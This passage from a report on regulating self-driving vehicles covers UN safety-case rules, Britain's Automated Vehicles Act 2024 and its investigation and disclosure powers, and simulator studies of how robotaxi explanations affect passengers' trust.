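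The rules are less clear about what must follow from such a finding. According to UNECE, the European Commission proposed wording in April 2026 that tied monitoring and reporting to analysis and system updates, but deleted the word "expected" to avoid implying an obligation. Its October paper, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), goes further and proposes explicit links from findings to corrective action and to a review of the vehicle's approval. That would give the authority a clearer basis for reopening a case it had already accepted.

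The Commission also wants manufacturers to track leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before anyone crashes. Its researchers tested two on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers. They scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

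These scores are good, but they don't make the indicators reliable for identifying individual events. Suppose an indicator catches 80 percent of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 20 percent of ordinary ones. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, it will raise about 2,500 false alarms for every dangerous moment it catches. A sudden rise in alarms across a fleet would still be worth investigating. The study also used human drivers, and a self-driving car may keep different distances without being more dangerous.

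### Whether an auditor can rely on a safety case

A company that writes a safety case sets out to show that its product is safe, and people tend to find evidence for a conclusion they already hold. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise.

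Supporters of safety cases can reply that weak points are easier to find in a structured argument than in a pile of test reports. In the example above, a reader can see that everything depends on the prediction. But reviewers have to want to find the weak points. The Alliance would let manufacturers use internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, partly because outsiders raise confidentiality problems and may be in short supply. Using an outsider is no guarantee either, since the Nimrod review also criticised the independent adviser. A better protection is for the company to commit in advance to the result that would refute each claim, such as 30 failures in a week, because a number it chose itself is harder to explain away.

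Auditors also depend on the manufacturer for most of their evidence. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance argues that no country currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR envisages. It uses this to argue against requiring approval before deployment, but limited capacity is also a reason to worry about any approval that an authority grants.

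Confirmatory tests are the best check on the manufacturer's evidence, provided the authority picks scenarios the manufacturer has not prepared for. An auditor could recreate the unmarked crossing on a track, put a dummy behind a parked van and vary when it steps out. A few dozen runs can expose a system that fails often in a situation the company left out, though they cannot confirm a rate of one in 10,000. Auditors can also ask for the raw results of a random sample of tests, including abandoned ones, so that the company doesn't choose which results they see. Much depends on which authority a manufacturer goes to first, because countries need not run confirmatory tests and others may have to recognise the resulting approvals.

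Audits become more complicated when a supplier makes the ADS. In October, a paper from Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency examined whether an authority could approve an ADS separately from the vehicle, as it already does for parts such as tyres. A supplier could then go through one audit instead of one for every carmaker. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the paper warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. An auditor of the finished car might have to rely on a carmaker that does not fully understand the system it bought.

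#### Software with no written rules

Parts of Uber's system followed rules that an auditor could have read, such as the one-second braking delay. An end-to-end system, which uses a single AI model for everything from interpreting the sensors to deciding how to drive, may contain no such rules. In a paper for the October meeting, Japan listed the resulting concerns: decisions are hard to understand and reproduce, and root causes are hard to find after accidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules.

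If a driving model has no distinct stages for detecting, predicting and planning, a safety case can still make claims about how it behaves. An auditor can count how often the car yields to pedestrians without finding a rule about them in the model. But the company can't support each step of the argument separately, so it has to rely more on tests of the whole system, which provide less evidence about situations nobody tried. When the car fails to yield, the company may also be unable to tell which step went wrong.

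The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would govern how a manufacturer handles data, develops and checks models, and controls changes. One aim, according to GlobalAutoRegs, is to avoid requiring a new approval from authorities for every model update. Good records of training data and changes would help an auditor find out what the manufacturer had done, but they would not show whether an update had made the car worse at yielding. Even a small change to a learned model can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. If authorities do not re-approve an update, the manufacturer should at least have to repeat the tests supporting any claim the update could affect.

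According to GlobalAutoRegs, a separate UN group on AI is drafting a reference document that treats training data as part of safety engineering and calls for several sources of evidence. This is sensible for end-to-end systems. If track tests, simulation and road data all agree, they are unlikely to share an error, unless the company used the same recordings to build the simulation and train the model.

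### The guidance and the autumn amendments

The rules leave many terms open to interpretation, so a guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply them consistently. It covers the structure of safety cases, confirmatory tests and reporting templates without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some countries wanted it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The forum had it on the agenda for November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation No. 185 may therefore take effect about two months before its guidance is final.

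Guidance matters because terms such as "competent and careful human driver" can be defined in different ways. One proposed passage, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they define this driver, without presuming that any one method is better. This would give companies a good deal of freedom. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver in Santa Monica, for example, tested the car's reaction time but not its choice of speed. An auditor who accepted a test of reaction time alone would be applying a weaker standard than "competent and careful" suggests.

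The drafting group met in Sydney in October to plan its next phase. Britain brought a long list of faults in the texts, including a definition of "critical occurrence" that it considers logically inconsistent, missing rows in the reporting templates, and undefined units. It also found assessment provisions with no matching requirement, and requirements that no assessment provision covers. The uncovered requirements are more worrying, because a manufacturer could fail to meet one without any auditor being told to check it.

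Other proposals would change what companies have to do. Besides the links to corrective action, the Commission wants:

- an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet
- more consistent audits, with mutual recognition of the certificates
- a division of duties between the manufacturer and the operator
- measurable criteria for each class of occurrence.

The division of duties matters for robotaxis, because the company that designed the driving system may not be the one running the fleet and collecting its data. Britain also wants the group to consider what a car should do when expected help from a remote assistant does not arrive. New rules could cover wrong answers from remote assistants as well, like the one in the Austin school bus incident.

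An amendment proposed by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council would require the system to promptly tell the user if it stops a handover of control to them, and why. The reason would often be simple, for example that the user was not ready to drive.

The group's mandate provides for at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Meanwhile, authorities and manufacturers can compare how they apply the rules in a series of workshops that began on 15 October. The amendments already before the working party for January 2027 only correct spelling and paragraph numbers in the GTR, GlobalAutoRegs notes.

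### The American position

The United States helped write the GTR and supported it, but has not committed to adopting it as law. NHTSA asked for comments in January on whether the draft was technically sound, whether it conflicted with American standards and how it would affect innovation. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, supported the draft's focus on performance instead of prescriptive rules.

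The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also supported adoption by the UN, but objected to putting the text directly into American safety standards. By law, those standards must set objective requirements for the vehicle, and "competent and careful" has no agreed measure. The Alliance added that reviewing a safety case before deployment amounts to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to do. It suggested that NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate regulation on documents and audit them.

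Consumer Reports wants NHTSA or outside experts to assess independently whether a system is safe enough, so that the manufacturer does not decide alone. It also wants companies to report the miles they drive and whether a remote assistant was involved in an incident. The two organisations agree that NHTSA could demand a safety case, but disagree about whether anyone outside the company must be satisfied with it before the cars carry passengers.

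For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, the agency invited comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance, and it will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Companies could ignore the guidance, so it would fall short of the compulsory self-assessments that the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash.

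## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024: one law with all three timings

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the UK government question a company before its self-driving vehicles enter service, while they are running and after an incident. Parliament passed it on 20 May 2024 for England, Wales and Scotland but left much of the detail to regulations. The government has not yet authorised any vehicle under the Act, so its main powers remain untried.

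The Act grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that advise on law reform. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), followed three rounds of consultation. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the Act adopts many of their recommendations. The commissions wanted to stop prosecuting the person in the driving seat for how a car drives itself. Instead, a regulator would deal with a company over bad driving, with the emphasis on finding out what happened.

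### Authorisation

Under section 1, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The transport secretary decides whether it passes, and section 4 requires the authorisation to state where and in what circumstances it does. Section 6 makes one company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for the vehicle. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and be capable of ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. For trips with nobody on board in a position to drive, section 12 provides for a licensed operator, which must detect and deal with problems during the trip.

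Regulations under section 5, rather than the Act itself, will specify what a company must explain to obtain an authorisation. The Law Commissions wanted companies applying to run driverless vehicles to submit a safety case. The Act's offences for misleading safety information cover applicants, so once they are in force, a company that misreports its test results could be prosecuted even if it is never authorised.

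### Questions while the vehicles are running

Section 17 lets the transport secretary send either company an information notice, and section 18 lets the secretary send a notice requiring it to provide someone for interview. The notices can be used only for purposes listed in section 16. One is to investigate "whether, how or why" a vehicle committed a traffic infraction, which means doing something that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if a person were driving. Another is to check that the vehicle still passes the self-driving test, so officials can also ask about odd behaviour that broke no traffic rule.

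In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues complained that the Scottish Law Commission's proposals did not directly address explainability. The Act still doesn't require a vehicle to record its reasons, but a notice under it can demand information in a form that doesn't yet exist. Officials could ask for a playback showing the car's planned path instead of a raw log. They can also ask to interview anyone who has done paid work for the company, even if they have no other connection with the UK. This could include a remote assistant abroad, like the one in Michigan whose wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Texas.

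It is less clear whether a notice could make a company replay an altered scene, as in Doshi-Velez and colleagues' test. A replay would produce new information instead of converting what the company already has, and no court has decided whether a notice can require this.

Officials set the deadline in each notice. The Act has no minimum or maximum, so they could ask for video by the evening and design records within two months. If the company does not comply, the transport secretary can seek a court order or impose a penalty that grows by the day. A justice of the peace can also grant a search warrant, including when the matter is too urgent for a notice. The Law Commissions recommended search powers because the police can normally search only if they suspect a crime, and there may be no crime when the system was driving.

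A company may withhold legally privileged material, such as its lawyers' advice. If it has lawyers run its internal review after a serious crash, that review might be privileged, though the vehicle's logs would not be. The Act does not override data protection law either. But a company cannot refuse to disclose information because it is confidential or a trade secret, since under section 95 a disclosure the Act requires breaches no duty of confidence. Officials who pass the information on without authority commit an offence.

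An individual can refuse to answer only with a reasonable excuse, but prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against that person, except in cases about false or withheld information.

### False and withheld safety information

The Law Commissions proposed a duty of candour rather than the prosecution of companies for offences such as causing death by dangerous driving, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Act backs this duty with several offences.

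| Offence | Section | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to answer a notice, or answering it falsely | 20 | 2 years |
| Giving false or misleading safety information, failing to provide it when required, or destroying it to keep it from officials | 24 | 5 years |
| Committing a section 24 offence that conceals a risk which then kills or seriously injures someone | 25 | 14 years |
| Obstructing an incident inspector, or knowingly or recklessly misleading one | 66 | 2 years |

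Companies can be fined for giving false information relevant to safety or for leaving such information out, and prosecutors need not prove that they meant to deceive anyone. Under section 24, information counts as relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. A company has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

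A company that fails to provide information commits an offence only if a regulation or notice required it to do so. Otherwise, it breaks the law only if what it did tell officials was misleading. Cruise's silence about the dragging during its briefings would be a borderline case. Whether companies in Britain have a real duty to volunteer bad news therefore depends on reporting rules that ministers have yet to make.

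Regulations under section 15 may require each company to nominate someone, with their consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated person commits it too, even if they did not know about it. To escape conviction, they must prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. The wording of section 25 appears to expose them to the 14-year sentence as well.

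If an engineer left a near miss out of a compulsory report, the nominated person would have to show how they checked such reports, for example by having someone compare them with the logs. Because they could go to prison, the nominated person will probably want to see the footage before a report goes out. They may also want a lawyer to check every sentence, which would slow the reports down. Other senior managers are liable under section 27 only if they consented to or connived in the offence.

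### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The Act also creates inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, whose job under section 61 is to understand and reduce risks, not to establish blame or liability. They can investigate an incident on a road that arises from the presence of an authorised vehicle if it caused damage or could have done. They can demand information from anyone, including the police, and forbid people to move or alter evidence. They can interview a witness before the police do. The Act sets no deadline for answering the inspectors' demands or for finishing a report. The report may contain findings from which readers can infer blame, but it can't give an opinion on who is to blame.

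The main argument for this separation is that people will tell investigators more if their answers won't be used to punish them. Separation also affects how far an investigation goes, because an enforcement team can stop once it has proved a breach, while an inspector still has to ask what else would have prevented the incident.

The evidence from aviation is mostly an analogy. In Robohub's *Robust and transparent governance is key to building trust in driverless cars* (2016), Alan Winfield, who later worked on IEEE's transparency standard, attributed airliners' safety to tough certification and rapid, robust accident investigation, and proposed a similar investigation branch for driverless cars. But better aircraft and training have also made flying safer. International rules have also long required air accident investigations to avoid blame, so it is hard to find countries that assign blame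 to compare with those that don't. The Tempe investigation offers more direct support, because Uber took part and supplied data that made the company look bad.

The Law Commissions asked about a specialist investigation unit, and 67 of the 82 people and organisations that answered were in favour. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents expected automated cars to malfunction in ways unfamiliar to coroners and police officers. Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software, thought the unit could find patterns across several companies' systems, such as odd road designs that contributed to collisions.

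The separation is not yet complete, because regulations have yet to set whether courts can use inspectors' reports and the evidence inspectors collect. Aviation is less reassuring here, since in 2014 the English Court of Appeal allowed an air accident report as evidence in a claim for damages over a passenger's death. The vehicle's log has little protection in any case, because the transport secretary can obtain the company's copy by issuing a notice.

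The inspectors are also less independent than the unit the Law Commissions recommended. They are civil servants who report to the transport secretary, who also authorises the vehicles, so an inspector may have to conclude that their own department should not have authorised a car. This arrangement is not unusual, since Britain's air, marine and rail investigators belong to the same department.

### A taxi stops on a level crossing

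Suppose a driverless taxi follows a queue of traffic onto a level crossing and stops with its rear wheels on the rails. The queue clears after 40 seconds and the taxi drives on. A train passes four minutes later.

| Power | When officials can use it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Police direction or seizure (sections 57 and 58) | While the taxi is blocking the crossing or causing danger | A clear track, but no explanation |
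| Inspector's investigation (sections 62 to 64) | At once, because the incident could have caused damage | Preserved logs and, eventually, a cause |
| Information or interview notice (sections 17 and 18) | When it serves a listed purpose, such as checking the self-driving test | The company's own account, given under threat of prosecution |
| Suspension or tighter limits (section 8) | On suspicion that the taxi broke a traffic rule or no longer passes the test | Less danger while the enquiry continues |

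The taxi has left before any police officer arrives, so the inspector's power, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, is the first that could produce an explanation. The inspector could order the company that day not to alter the logs, which could keep it from overwriting them. The inspector might find that the system had recognised the crossing but predicted that the queue would keep moving. Rail accident investigators may also look into the incident, and section 72 allows the vehicle inspectors to support them.

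The transport secretary would ask narrower questions: whether the authorisation covered level crossings, whether the company had tested what its cars do when traffic stops on one, and whether every taxi in the fleet would do the same. If every taxi would, the secretary could temporarily ban the fleet from routes with level crossings and hear the company's objections afterwards.

All of this depends on somebody reporting the stop. Section 40 lets the transport secretary require reports from the police and highway authorities. It does not cover Network Rail, whose signaller might be the only outsider to have seen the taxi, although other regulations could require Network Rail to inform the inspectors.

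### How long to keep the record

The taxi might also have no lasting record of the stop. The Law Commissions recommended that, for insurance claims, vehicles record at least the date, time and location whenever the system is switched on or off, asks a person to take over, or detects a collision. None of these happened at the crossing. If the taxi switched on its driving system at the depot at 6 a.m. and ran all day, this minimum record might not even show that it had been at the crossing. The commissions left regulators free to require more.

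They wanted companies to keep this record for 39 months. An injured person in Britain normally has three years to bring a claim, and claims often arrive just before the deadline. The extra three months would give the insurer time to request the data and the company time to find them. Under a 2018 law, insurers compensate the victim directly when a self-driving car causes an accident, then recover the money from anyone else who is liable. They need the data to do this. A recorder in the car might hold only about six months of entries, so the company would have to upload them to a server.

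The commissions had earlier considered making victims notify the police or an insurer within a set period, such as six months, so that somebody could preserve the data. Claimants' groups objected that people might have good reasons for delaying. When the commissions proposed keeping the data for three years instead, half of those who responded agreed, and the rest were split between those who thought this too long and those who thought it too short. The commissions chose caution because a government could shorten the period later but could not recover data that had already been deleted.

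Even 39 months is too short for some children. In England, a girl injured at nine can sue until she is 21, which is almost nine years after the company could have deleted the record.

Insurers and companies also disagreed about sharing the data. Insurers feared companies would favour their insurance partners, and companies feared insurers would search the data for evidence to use in product liability claims. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, thought access to the data would "ensure rapid and efficient compensation", according to The CHO's *Law Commission Report on AVs*.

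CIR Magazine's *Automated Vehicles* reported concerns about privacy and the cost of storing "such massive volumes of data", and MLex's *UK report on automated cars spotlights major data-protection questions ahead* raised similar points. The cost objection is weak for the minimum record. The Law Commissions expected around 5,000 entries a year, or about 16,000 over 39 months. At 100 bytes each, they would need less than 2 MB per car. The privacy objection is stronger because the record includes locations.

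A record that small can show an insurer whether the system was driving but not why the taxi stopped. The Law Commissions acknowledged this and cited a study for the British Standards Institution, which recommended that vehicles record what the system "saw", how it classified each object and what it predicted the object would do. Those data would meet much of the National Physical Laboratory's advice on questioning systems after an incident. But the commissions left the standards for such data to later work, and the Act sets no retention period. Section 14 allows regulations to require companies to collect and share data, including with insurers.

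### What is in force in late 2026

Part 1 of the Act, which covers authorisation, notices and safety information, contains provisions that are not yet in force, according to the Act's official online text. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027.

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to Bourne's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2026). The government also plans to use them in annual evaluations of how fleets perform, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a *Letter from the Minister for Roads and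 Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

The regulations are at an earlier stage. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the Future of Automated Vehicles* describes a call for evidence on them that opened on 4 December 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* reports that it closed the following March. Ministers still have to decide what companies must report without being asked, how long they must keep data, and the maximum penalties for failing to comply.

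Passenger services can start sooner under a separate permit scheme in sections 82 to 90. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. A permit can require its holder to collect and share information, and the holder must publish reports on how it protects passengers. But a permit can cover an unauthorised trial vehicle, while the notices apply only to authorised companies and licensed operators, and the inspectors can investigate only incidents involving vehicles that are or were authorised. If an unauthorised pilot taxi stopped on a level crossing, its operator would have to explain the stop only if the permit, the police or the rail investigators required it.

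## Passengers who ask why: experiments on explanations during the ride

Britain's Act gives its powers to officials. A passenger who wants to know why the car just braked depends on whatever explanation the company has built into it, which can be very little. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in China and took 22 rides themselves. One rider said the car sometimes announced that "the traffic situation is a bit complex", apparently always in the same words. Another said the car gave no reason, in speech or text, when it braked hard.

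Most of the riders wanted explanations for unusual events such as emergency braking, a breakdown or a long stop. Others also wanted them for lane changes and acceleration. All the riders were under 30, and interviews can only show what people think they want. Researchers have mostly used driving simulators to find out how explanations affect passengers.

### What the car says, and when

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) varied what a car told its driver. They had 64 Stanford students drive a simulated 12 km course in a car that braked by itself when a collision was imminent. The students heard what the car was about to do ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or nothing.

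Students who heard a reason rated the car more highly on qualities such as helpfulness and reliability, with an average score of 24.3, apparently out of 40, against 21.4 for the others. The difference is moderate, at a little over half a standard deviation. Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both what it was doing and why. But those who heard both also had the most negative feelings, perhaps because it was too much to take in while driving. The evidence for this effect on feelings is weaker than reported, since the test statistic implies a probability of about 0.02, not the published "p < 0.001".

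Because the students were still steering, the results on how well they drove don't apply to robotaxi passengers, who don't steer. Passengers might still share the students' preference for being given reasons.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) put 32 participants in a simulated car that did all the driving. Each took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive, such as an approaching police car or a sudden change of route. On one drive the car explained itself seven seconds before acting, and on another it did so within a second after acting. On a third it said nothing, and on the fourth it explained its plan and asked for permission.

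Participants trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand, significantly more than on any of the other drives. Explaining afterwards did not raise trust significantly compared with silence. Asking permission did not help much, and people rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained first. Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the four drives. According to *To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier experiment led by Jacob Haspiel also favoured explanations before the action. Haspiel worked on both experiments, however, so they are not fully independent.

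The car that explained beforehand met an oversized vehicle, while the one that explained afterwards met a truck that stopped abruptly. Some of the difference in trust may therefore be due to the truck's abrupt stop rather than to when the car explained itself.

Even if the timing effect is real, a car can rarely explain its actions in advance when passengers most want a reason. At 30 mph, a car travels about 94 metres in seven seconds. It can announce a change of route that far ahead, but when a child runs out from behind a parked car, it has to brake before it can explain why.

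### Which moments call for an explanation

A car that explains only some of its actions needs a way to choose which ones. Shen and colleagues showed 18 people 38 short driving videos online and asked how necessary an explanation would be for a passenger, on a scale from 1 to 10. The videos' average ratings ranged from 2.3 to 8.2. Viewers tended to agree about near-crashes and sudden braking but disagreed widely about ordinary driving. The standard deviation for each video averaged almost 3 points, a large spread on a ten-point scale.

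Near-crashes were only weakly correlated with the ratings (0.18), accounting for about 3 percent of the variation, yet the paper treats them as a strong sign that people need an explanation. Aggressive drivers gave scores 18 percent lower than cautious drivers did. The team also trained a model to predict from camera video when a passenger would need an explanation. It scored at most 0.68 on a scale where guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1, so a car that relied on it would often give unwanted explanations or fail to give wanted ones.

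In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested visual explanations in real vehicles on the road instead of simulators, using mixed reality to overlay them on the view. The explanations showed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, and appeared either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved people's awareness of the situation and their ratings of trust, safety and usability, without adding to their mental burden.

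This worked even though the display did not explain why the car acted as it did. Passengers may mainly want to know that the car has seen the cyclist. Kim and colleagues also concluded that the car could use estimated traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly if passengers feel overwhelmed. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) interpret the study as showing that riders prefer explanations in risky moments to constant explanations.

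### When the explanation exposes a mistake

A detailed explanation can reveal that the car has misread the scene. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the car's spoken explanations used the vague terms "vehicles", "road users" and "traffic signs". On the other two, the explanations were specific, and the researchers inserted errors, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. The car drove safely and obeyed the rules on all three rides. Participants rated their feelings from 1 to 7.

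| Ride | Wrong explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Any errors hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People felt less safe and more anxious when half the specific explanations were wrong than when only one was. Both differences were about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The results do not support the abstract's claim that vague explanations also made people feel less safe, since people rated the vague ride only 0.04 points lower on safety than the specific ride with one error.

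These findings come from a single experiment reported in three papers. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) had already described the first two rides and reported identical averages, and Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) published the journal version. The 2023 analysis found that specific explanations made people want to take over more than vague ones did, even with only one error. It suggests that people understood the car's reasoning well enough to disagree with it.

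The researchers designed the errors in this experiment to be harmless, but similar labelling errors contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. A passenger who hears the car call a pedestrian a cyclist cannot tell whether the error is dangerous. Some of the anxiety on the third ride was therefore reasonable, and a vague message would have prevented it by hiding the errors. A company that wants calm passengers has a reason to be vague, and a regulator that judged explanations by how much passengers trusted the car would encourage vagueness.

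Explanations can put more than comfort at risk if people act on them. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) warn that existing explanation methods may not give users the information they need, and that applying them naively to self-driving vehicles could even make people's decisions worse.

### Commentary, triggers or answers on request

A designer can have the car comment constantly, speak only when something risky or surprising happens, or wait for a question. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared a car that spoke at every event with a more selective one. The 41 participants, aged 19 to 30, sat in the passenger seat in virtual reality and either watched the road or used a phone. The researchers had decided in advance whether the selective car would speak at once, wait 20 seconds or stay silent for each event.

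People found the selective car much less interruptive than the talkative one (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale). They also found its choices about when to speak more appropriate. But they rated the talkative car more useful (4.51 against 3.71). They found the selective car less useful when it stayed silent, but not significantly less useful when it delayed a message. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely".

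Average trust was almost identical, at 4.95 for the talkative car and 4.96 for the selective one. But people who already trusted self-driving cars tended to trust the selective car more than the talkative one, while sceptics did the opposite, a strong correlation of 0.72. One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Explaining less may therefore work worst for sceptics, the people whom explanations are supposed to win over.

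Small differences in this study deserve some caution. When an emergency vehicle approached, both cars gave the same message at the same moment, yet the interruption ratings differed by more than half a point. People probably judged each message partly by how much the car had talked before it.

The table sets this evidence beside the earlier experiments.

| Design | Trust | Workload and interruption | Anxiety |
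|---|---|---|---|
| Constant commentary | Hamid and colleagues found no average gain over selective speech | Speech interrupted people more, but Kim and colleagues' display of what the car perceived added no mental burden | Omeiza and colleagues found that it rose when many explanations were wrong |
| Triggered by risk or surprise | Du and colleagues found a gain only when the explanation came before the action | Du and colleagues found no significant change in workload | Du and colleagues found no significant change |
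| Only when asked | Not tested in these experiments | Not tested, though the car would not interrupt uninvited | Not tested |

A legal right to ask would require cars that can answer passengers' questions, and evidence on that design is missing. Atakishiyev and colleagues said in 2024 that researchers had not investigated such questions well. In a small trial, they showed an AI model five driving scenes and asked it about each one. It answered ordinary questions correctly but failed on misleading ones, such as why a car was turning left when it was turning right. A nervous passenger, or one who cannot see the road, might well ask a question based on a mistake.

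An explanation given on request usually comes after the action. In Du and colleagues' experiment, explanations given after the action did not increase trust, but the participants had not asked for them, and passengers who ask may value them more. Hamid and colleagues' results also suggest that a message can still be useful 20 seconds late. The main weakness of waiting for questions is that a passenger absorbed in a phone may not notice anything to ask about.

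For now, the evidence favours combining a quiet display of what the car perceives, spoken explanations when something surprising happens, and further explanation for passengers who ask. None of these studies tested all three together, and most of the rides lasted only minutes. Regular riders may stop wanting explanations they valued on their first trip.

### Whether the law should require an answer

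Almost all of these results concern passengers' feelings, and a passenger can feel safe in a dangerous car. In their review, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) write that a driver who may have to take control needs information to drive safely, while in a fully automated car transparency may serve mainly to increase trust and comfort. A passenger who learns that the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist usually cannot steer, brake or correct the label.

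One of Deng and He's rides was an exception. The car drove so slowly that the researcher on board panicked and wanted to get out. With no obvious emergency button, the researcher eventually found a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service, and a remote safety driver stopped the car. Nobody explained afterwards what had gone wrong. A quick explanation could have helped the researcher decide whether to stay in the car, but in an emergency a visible stop button would have been more useful.

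The best argument for leaving explanations to the market is that passengers, unlike Molly's family, are customers who can take their business elsewhere, so a company that frightens its riders will lose them. Companies can also adjust how much the car says to suit each passenger. A single rule would do this badly when people disagree as much as they did in the studies by Shen and colleagues and Hamid and colleagues.

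Another problem with requiring immediate explanations is that the software may have misjudged the situation. If someone had been inside the Cruise car in San Francisco and asked why it was moving again, a faithful answer would have been that it was pulling over after a side collision, as the software had wrongly concluded. The passenger would have had no reason to suspect that a woman was under the car.

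Competition has not yet produced good explanations everywhere. Apollo Go, the Chinese service that most of Deng and He's interviewees had used, had provided 17 million rides by November 2025, yet its riders were still describing stock phrases or silence. Companies compete for riders partly on reassurance, which they can often provide more easily with a soothing phrase than with a true account. The market may also neglect small groups, such as blind passengers, who cannot see why the car has stopped. Equal access is a good reason to require spoken information for them, whatever its effect on average trust.

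A passenger's question can also help people outside the car. It could expose dangerous driving that crash reports do not cover, such as Waymo's school bus violations, but only if the company keeps and reviews the data.

The experiments are too weak to justify requiring every car to have an instant "why did you do that?" function, the third level for users in IEEE's draft standard. There is a better case for requiring companies to let a passenger flag a moment, save the log around it and provide an answer later. Storing a minute of the object log would cost almost nothing. To keep the work manageable, a rule could require a person to check the log only for certain events, such as hard braking, a long unexplained stop or a suspected near miss. The answer might arrive the next day, too late to calm anyone during the ride, but the company would have had time to check whether the car's own explanation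 was true.

### What EU law lets people ask

The University of York quotes a recommendation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory that vehicles' decisions be explainable in a way "similar to GDPR". The GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, contains a right to ask about automated decisions, but it fits driving poorly.

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are mainly decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Typical examples are refusing credit or rejecting a job application.

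The EU Court of Justice explained what the right to an explanation requires in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This is close to Doshi-Velez and colleagues' question about whether changing a factor would have changed the decision. If a company says that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

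A passenger could rarely use this right to ask why the car braked. The car normally brakes because of what is on the road, without using the passenger's personal data to make a decision about them. The right is more likely to apply if the company's software automatically bans someone from the service because of their past behaviour. Even then, the ban would have to affect that person significantly, which is easier to show in a town with no other transport than in one with plenty of taxis.

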